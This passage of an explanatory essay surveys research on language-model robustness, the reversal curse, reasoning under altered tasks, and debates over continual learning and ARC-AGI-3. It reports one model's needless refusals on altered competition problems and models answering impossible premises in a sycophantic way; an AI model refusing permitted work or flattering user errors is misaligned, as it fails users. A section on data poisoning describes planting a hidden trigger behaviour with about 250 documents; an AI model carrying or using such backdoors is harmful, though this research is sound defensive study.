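This loss matters most for new problems. A model can learn an established programming language from old answers, but when a library update introduces a fault, someone has to encounter it and record what happened. A coding agent can sometimes do this by running the program. When people find the fault, they increasingly describe it to a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot keeps the record. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable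 as model-written text spread, and the companies with the most users now have the most of this data.

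## Robustness when questions differ from the training text

When an update changes how a software library works, a model trained on old forum answers may keep recommending the old way. This is an example of distribution shift, which means that the questions people ask no longer match the text the model learned from. A model is robust to a shift if it performs about as well after the shift as before.

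An average score is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose a model fails every question of one kind, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 questions on a test. Those failures lower its score by only 0.01 percentage points. If a law firm then uses the model for work in which one question in five is of that kind, they lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Robustness is also hard to test fairly. If the altered questions are harder than the originals, a lower score may reflect only the extra difficulty. Researchers rarely know what a commercial model's training text contains, so a question that seems new may already be in it.

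### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

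To check whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that accuracy depends on the documents themselves. They also estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

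That estimate now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google and the Technion, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, with two wordings in each direction. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, and as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly.

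GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned. The table compares facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
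| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because passing at least one of two tests is much easier than passing all of four. If the tests were independent, a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each one would meet the first standard 99 per cent of the time and the second only 66 per cent of the time. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

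Letting the models reason before they answer gives better evidence that they had stored facts they could not recall. With reasoning, models trained to reason correctly answered questions about 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. The questions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, needed no chain of deductions. Reasoning also made the models more consistent across attempts, so the improvement did not come just from more varied guesses. Reasoning seems to help a model find a fact it already has.

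The study provides less evidence about truly rare facts. Other websites copy Wikipedia and developers favour it as a source, so even a page with few readers may appear in a corpus many times. A fact from one company's records is a harder case, as is a monofact, which appears only once in the training text. The dependence on frequency that Kandpal and colleagues found has therefore weakened for encyclopedic facts and now shows up mostly in recall.

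### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often could not reverse facts in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model supplied the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when given a description, but the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given a name.

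A model trained on facts with the name first gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when given the description. Adding other facts in both orders to the training text did not help. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure at about the same time in models they had trained from scratch on invented biographies.

The training loss explains why this can happen. By Bayes' rule,

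P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) ÷ P(description).

When a name comes before a description in a training sentence, the loss rewards the model only for predicting the description from the name. A perfectly consistent reasoner that raised the probability of the description given the name would also raise the probability of the name given the description, but the loss doesn't require the model to keep these two probabilities consistent.

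Models fail on reversed questions partly because of how developers train them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. They also argue that more text alone would not solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even a corpus of trillions of tokens may give them in only one order.

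Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure was specific to facts it had learned in training.

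The gap is much smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts in the direction Wikipedia gave them and 74 per cent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, where a model only has to recognise the answer. These results show that reversed questions now cause few problems in practice. But other pages may give the same facts in the opposite order, so the results don't show that a current model could reverse a fact it had seen in only one order.

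The wording of a question mattered even less than its direction. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, so the same procedure decodes any message, common or strange. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 still did much better when the answer was a probable sentence, decoding 51 per cent of those messages correctly compared with 13 per cent when the answer was improbable. When asked to write a list of words in reverse order, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

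Common tasks were also easier than rare ones. Encoding a message by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is more than 100 times as common on the internet as shifting by 12, because people use it to hide jokes and spoilers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but almost unrelated to the encoded letters.

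One way to understand these errors is to treat decoding as weighing evidence:

odds of the right answer = odds from the letters × odds from ordinary English.

Suppose a model shifts letters fairly well, so that, based on the letters alone, the right sentence is 1,000 times as likely as a more common one. If the more common sentence is 10,000 times as likely in ordinary English, the model will still favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1. If the model shifted letters more reliably, it would have stronger evidence, and the bias towards common sentences would rarely change its answer. The same bias helps when the input is unreliable, such as a message with typing errors.

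This account fits the results in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Rare versions of tasks were mostly no longer a problem. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the usual first letter, although the rare version took far more reasoning tokens.

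When the researchers made the tasks harder, the difference in accuracy returned. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. Frequency therefore seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can do. Models can handle much harder tasks now than in 2024, so the percentages for o1 are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

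### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A model might do well at a task because it has learned a general method, or because it has learned the usual version of the task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried to distinguish these by changing one assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. For instance, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. The method children learn at school still works, except that they would carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, writes down 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63 instead of the usual 62.

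| How GPT-4 added two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 16 | Base 11 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 100% | 82.3% | 63.0% | 38.4% | 23.4% |
| Step by step | 98.2% | 60.2% | 74.0% | 56.5% | 38.6% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 88.4% |

GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of the drop. Familiarity with a base mattered more than its closeness to base 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which appear much more often in text because programmers use them, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10.

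The other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent when the starting positions of knights and bishops were swapped. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The drop was smaller, from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent, on logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models both reasoned and recited. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, and those that were best at the ordinary tasks were usually best at the altered ones too. As the last row of the table shows, 16 examples raised accuracy in base 9 to 88.4 per cent. That is too few examples to learn addition from scratch, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the method, but it could not reliably adapt it from an instruction alone. The researchers acknowledge that people might also do worse in base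 9 if they had to answer quickly.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had memorised the original answers would fail on these. In another test, they added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

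| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. With only 100 original problems, a score of 96 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall for o1-preview could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems, but all 25 took the same 100 problems, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have benefited.

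They also accept that their results would not be statistically significant under a test that Ivanova and colleagues prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) later found that the effect vanished for five models under every prompt tested, although it covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Chance cannot explain the drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant details. Models tended to turn any mention of a number into an operation, and often treated the word "discount" as a signal to multiply. This is a failure to work out what the question requires, but it does not show that the models could not reason at all, since a person who falls for a trick question can usually still do arithmetic.

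Progress since then has been uneven. *MathRobust-LV* (October 2025) still found that every model it tested did worse on the GSM-Symbolic problems than on the originals. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most changes to format and wording well. They did much worse when they should have declined to answer, especially when a question had an impossible premise, such as a shopper who returns more apples than she bought. Calculating an answer anyway resembles sycophancy, because the answer builds on the user's mistake instead of correcting it.

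Other tests use competition problems, which leave more room for errors. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent, while the open models Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 fell to zero on some of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. A needless refusal still fails the user, but it is more likely to come from later training than from the training text.

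The small losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are encouraging but not conclusive. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so a model that recognises one can still recall its answer if the change leaves that answer the same. Changing the numbers so that the answer changes would rule this out. Frontier models can also still fail on altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples from a mathematics competition for AI in which changes such as new variable names or irrelevant information lowered their accuracy, but these examples do not show how common such failures are.

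### Errors and tampering in the training text

Errors in the training text can also mislead a model about familiar questions, especially if the errors are consistent. In another experiment, Krestnikov gave each mathematics problem one correct solution and one of about 17 possible wrong ones. When the choice of wrong solution followed no pattern that the models could learn, they assigned about 55 per cent of the probability to the correct solution. When it followed a learnable pattern, that share fell to about 43 per cent in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, though the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one given for that problem.

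Someone who wants to mislead a model can add consistent text to its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it is possible because developers collect much of their text from public websites that anyone can write or edit. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. This makes poisoning easier than it would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, since corpora now contain trillions of tokens.

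250 documents would be about one in 39 million of the 9.7 billion web documents that the Olmo 3 developers kept. Nobody has shown that so few would be enough to plant a behaviour in a model trained on that much text, and the experiment tested only a simple behaviour, writing nonsense in response to a particular phrase. Developers also filter their text and train the model further, which may remove some planted behaviours.

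Clean text offers little protection against documents poisoned with a planted phrase, because it almost never contains the phrase and so doesn't contradict them. By contrast, a large corpus usually includes corrections of popular misconceptions. Models also pick up rare facts by learning from a few documents, so developers cannot simply train this ability away. They have to check where the text came from and test the finished model.

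### Search, code and longer reasoning

Search is the most direct way to make up for facts missing from the training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document greatly reduced its dependence on how often the fact had appeared in training. The search system did slightly worse on rare facts, so some of the dependence remained. Search can also supply information about events and software changes that came after training. But a model that accepts whatever it finds can pick up false or planted text from search results, as it can from the training corpus.

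A program can add in base 9 or decode a cipher without being influenced by which answers are common, but it cannot correct a misreading of the question. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that letting a model run code did not make it more robust to the changes in GSM-Symbolic, because the model already handled the arithmetic reliably. If a model misreads a problem, the program it writes will contain the same mistake. For example, a model that wrongly excludes the five small kiwis would write 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, and the program would return 185 instead of 190.

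Longer reasoning helps with recall, reversed questions and unusual versions of tasks, but it takes more time and computing. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only by reasoning first. To use longer reasoning or search efficiently, a system has to identify which questions need it.

Models' internal states contain some information about whether their answers are reliable. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned a model with 600 million parameters on invented biographies until it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly, then trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether its answers were reliable. The classifier scored about 74 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 53 for a classifier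 given only the text of the question and answer.

The classifier was less accurate at judging whether the model had seen the relevant biographies in training. It was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time when the model had seen all or none of the biographies a question concerned, but only about half the time when it had seen some of them. Real questions often mix familiar and unfamiliar material, as when a programmer asks how a well-known library works with one released last week.

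## Whether learning from human data limits generality

Some researchers conclude that models trained on human text cannot become fully general, because they don't retain what they learn in use. A programmer who spends a week with a newly released library still knows it a month later. A language model can use the library if the documentation is in its prompt, but its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts without that knowledge. Other researchers point out how quickly current models pick up unfamiliar tasks. The two groups disagree partly about what "general" means.

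### Range of tasks and efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet contrasted two views of intelligence. In one, intelligence is a collection of skills, so a system becomes more general as it masters more tasks. In the other, it is a general ability to learn, which Chollet proposed to measure by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes account of what was built into the system, how much practice it got, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, has adopted this definition.

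If two systems become equally skilled at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, the first learned far more efficiently, unless a programmer had already built the strategy into it.

Language models are the most general software anyone has built in terms of the range of tasks they can do, but their efficiency is harder to judge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and still do very badly on unfamiliar puzzles. It also warns that researchers who try to measure efficiency with one class of puzzle may instead measure aptitude for that class.

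### The argument for a limit

The usual argument that human data limit generality has three premises.

1. A model's competence comes from human data.
2. For some tasks, no such data exist.
3. A model does not go on learning once people are using it.
4. There are therefore tasks that it can neither do already nor learn to do, so its generality is limited.

The argument depends on the premise about learning in use, because a system that could learn any task while in use would not need data about it beforehand.

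In slides on the Deep RL Course website, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes AI as moving reluctantly, over seven decades, towards learning from experience, meaning what happens to a system when it acts. In the last of his four steps, knowing something means being able to predict experience. By that standard, a pretrained model's knowledge is mostly of what people write, which differs from knowledge of what will happen when it acts.

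In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton grant that language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality" through human text, examples and preferences. They think progress from human data alone is slowing, according to the summary in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), and they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. They do not set a fixed limit on how general models trained on human data can become.

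Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the narrowest version of the argument in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He argues that imitating people cannot give a model their ability to keep learning over long periods. His reasoning is roughly that practising a subject for a year changes a person's brain. To imitate that person at the end of the year, a model with fixed weights would have to work out the effect of those changes, and the only practical way to do that is to run a learning process that makes such changes. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never become superintelligent.

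### Predicting text is not the same as imitating its writers

Most of what a base model knows comes from human data, but this would limit the model only if human data could not teach anything beyond human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether predicting all the text on the internet requires no more intelligence than that of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

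One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest. If each prime has 300 digits, there are about 10²⁹⁷ candidates, and a model that cannot factor the product can do little better than guess, at a loss of about 987 bits. A model that could factor it would have a loss of at most about one bit, because it would not know which prime comes first. A model can therefore keep reducing its loss by improving well beyond what any human writer can do.

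This defeats the claim that the training objective limits models to human level, but it doesn't show how far training will take them. A few lists of primes are unlikely to teach a model a fast factoring method, which nobody has found for ordinary computers. People also face a prediction task with no obvious ceiling, and their abilities still have limits. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a person predicts the next piece of sense data at the same level of description at which an AI predicts tokens.

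The results models have achieved are better evidence. Some chess models, for example, outplayed the players they learned from. Developers have also moved part of the way towards what Silver and Sutton proposed. A model that writes a program and learns from whether the program passes its tests is learning from the results of its own actions, and systems trained partly in this way produced the proofs of 2026. But it would still be an exaggeration to say that open models such as Olmo 3 learn "mainly from experience", since Olmo 3's developers used most of their computing power on the base model.

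### Ciphers that nobody had read

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an encrypted letter that nobody has deciphered. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to read many such letters. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

The best-known case is an 1809 letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), which adds that different specialists normally do these two tasks. In September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic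 helped people read two messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine that had gone unsolved for years, though seven others remain unread. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) reports that the AI did historical research and reproduced how the machine worked.

Ciphers are unusual in that a correct solution largely proves itself. For a cipher that swaps each letter for another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty. Because English is so predictable, each letter of a message rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of keys:

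88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

When a message is longer than about 28 letters, usually only one key gives readable English. Ciphers with separate symbols for whole words have many more possible keys, so the solver needs a longer message to be sure.

A short cipher leaves more room for error. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, relayed a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a two-line cipher from a 1653 book in 44 minutes. Readers replied with a link to a refutation and a claim that the cipher is not where the solution requires it to be in the original book. Because the solution is disputed, this case is best left out of the count.

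Schneier thinks that AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing, as breaking the ciphers does. The training text contains many books on codebreaking, and plenty of French prose from Napoleon's time to compare the result with. The ciphers show that a model can do without a worked solution when it knows the general methods and can tell whether it has succeeded. This considerably weakens the argument for a limit, because many valuable problems, including the open conjectures, are of the same kind. The argument still applies to tasks for which people have recorded neither a method nor a way to recognise success.

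### Learning with fixed weights

Researchers disagree most about the premise about learning in use. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever later agreed. Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said there was evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

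A model already learns within a prompt. GPT-4 got much better at adding in base 9 after 16 worked examples, though its weights never changed. The amount of text the prompt can hold limits this kind of learning. A doctor who reads 20,000 words a day, 250 days a year, will read 50 million words in ten years, or about 67 million tokens. A model with a limit of a million tokens could hold less than two months of that reading.

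One way around this is for software to save a model's notes about its work and show it the relevant ones later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and longer prompts will do much of what people want from continual learning, and predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also describes how notes can mislead a model, giving the example of Kimi K2.5, which kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored.

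*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that notes and prompts may not be enough, because learning within a prompt mostly recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. When the paper appeared, no frontier model could learn by changing its weights during use.

Small research systems can learn to solve some puzzles without training on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand visual puzzles, including the examples supplied with the test puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the model solved 44 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests. It solved only 7 per cent in the harder second version, and people had designed the practice puzzles to contain every concept the test needed. Training a large assistant on new puzzles in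 this way is riskier, because new training can overwrite old abilities.

Byrnes's claim could still be true if developers solve that problem. In a comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he replies that the learning would then come from the code that collects data and updates the weights, not from imitation. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful as an argument for a limit, because it concerns what imitation alone can supply, and developers can add other parts to the system.

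### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how well an agent learns while in use. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to try the actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

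The best verified score at launch was 0.51 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other type, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. In the table, the standard score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the highest scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

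| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize answered that it uses the same set-up for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes both kinds of score. The gap between the two bears on continual learning because the weights are the same in both cases, so the model's memory of its own attempts accounts for a large part of what it can learn.

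Better-organised memory can help older models too. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Using Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 to retry the games that went badly, they scored 99 per cent on the public games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, took a similar approach with an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. The agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and their weights were not trained on the test games. They scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard.

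### Fewer moves, more money

GPT-6 Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. ARC Prize reports that the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, when run with the provider adapter. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by those who completed that level. Because this leaves out people who gave up, a score of 100 per cent is well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI puts the average tester's score at about 48 per cent.

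Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. The test set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so the run cost about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much as a person who completed a game. Cutting back on reasoning didn't save money. With the standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2 per cent, while the run with the most reasoning cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 per cent. A model that misunderstands a game probably wastes many moves, and each move costs money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on all three tests, found that efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand between systems of similar accuracy.

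The number of actions a system takes in a game is only part of the answer under Chollet's definition, which also covers what the system brought to the game. Astra brought all its pretraining and an unknown amount of practice on other puzzles. ARC Prize does not call Astra artificial general intelligence. The games in its tests are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and it plans a fourth test for early 2027 on what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas.

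### A child's hundred million words

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by adolescence. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, has had about 110,000 times as many.

The comparison leaves out everything a child learns without words. By a common estimate, the nerve from one eye carries about 10 million bits a second, which adds up to about 340 trillion bytes over 13 years of 16-hour days. The model's 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 trillion bytes of text, so the child receives more raw data. But most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and blind children learn to speak well without sight. Sight is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in learning language. Touch and movement may matter more, because a child who wonders what happens to a dropped cup can drop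 one and ask someone about the result.

Evolution also prepared the child. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters at 2 bits each, or less than 800 million bytes, which is far too little to specify every connection in a brain. People must inherit mostly a way of learning, plus some expectations about things such as objects and faces. A model has to get much of this from its corpus. Pretraining therefore does not correspond well to either evolution or childhood. It supplies a vast number of particular facts, as childhood does and evolution does not, but it also has to build the ability to learn from a prompt. Models are extraordinarily slow learners if pretraining is compared with childhood, but if it is compared with evolution, the fair comparison with childhood is what a model learns in use, and on ARC-AGI-3 the best models learn faster than people.

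The ratio also compares unequal results. No 13-year-old knows contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, and much of a model's corpus covers such subjects. Where text is plentiful, the inefficiency costs developers mainly money. It matters more for a language with a few thousand speakers, which children learn by growing up with it but which may have less text online than a child hears in a year.
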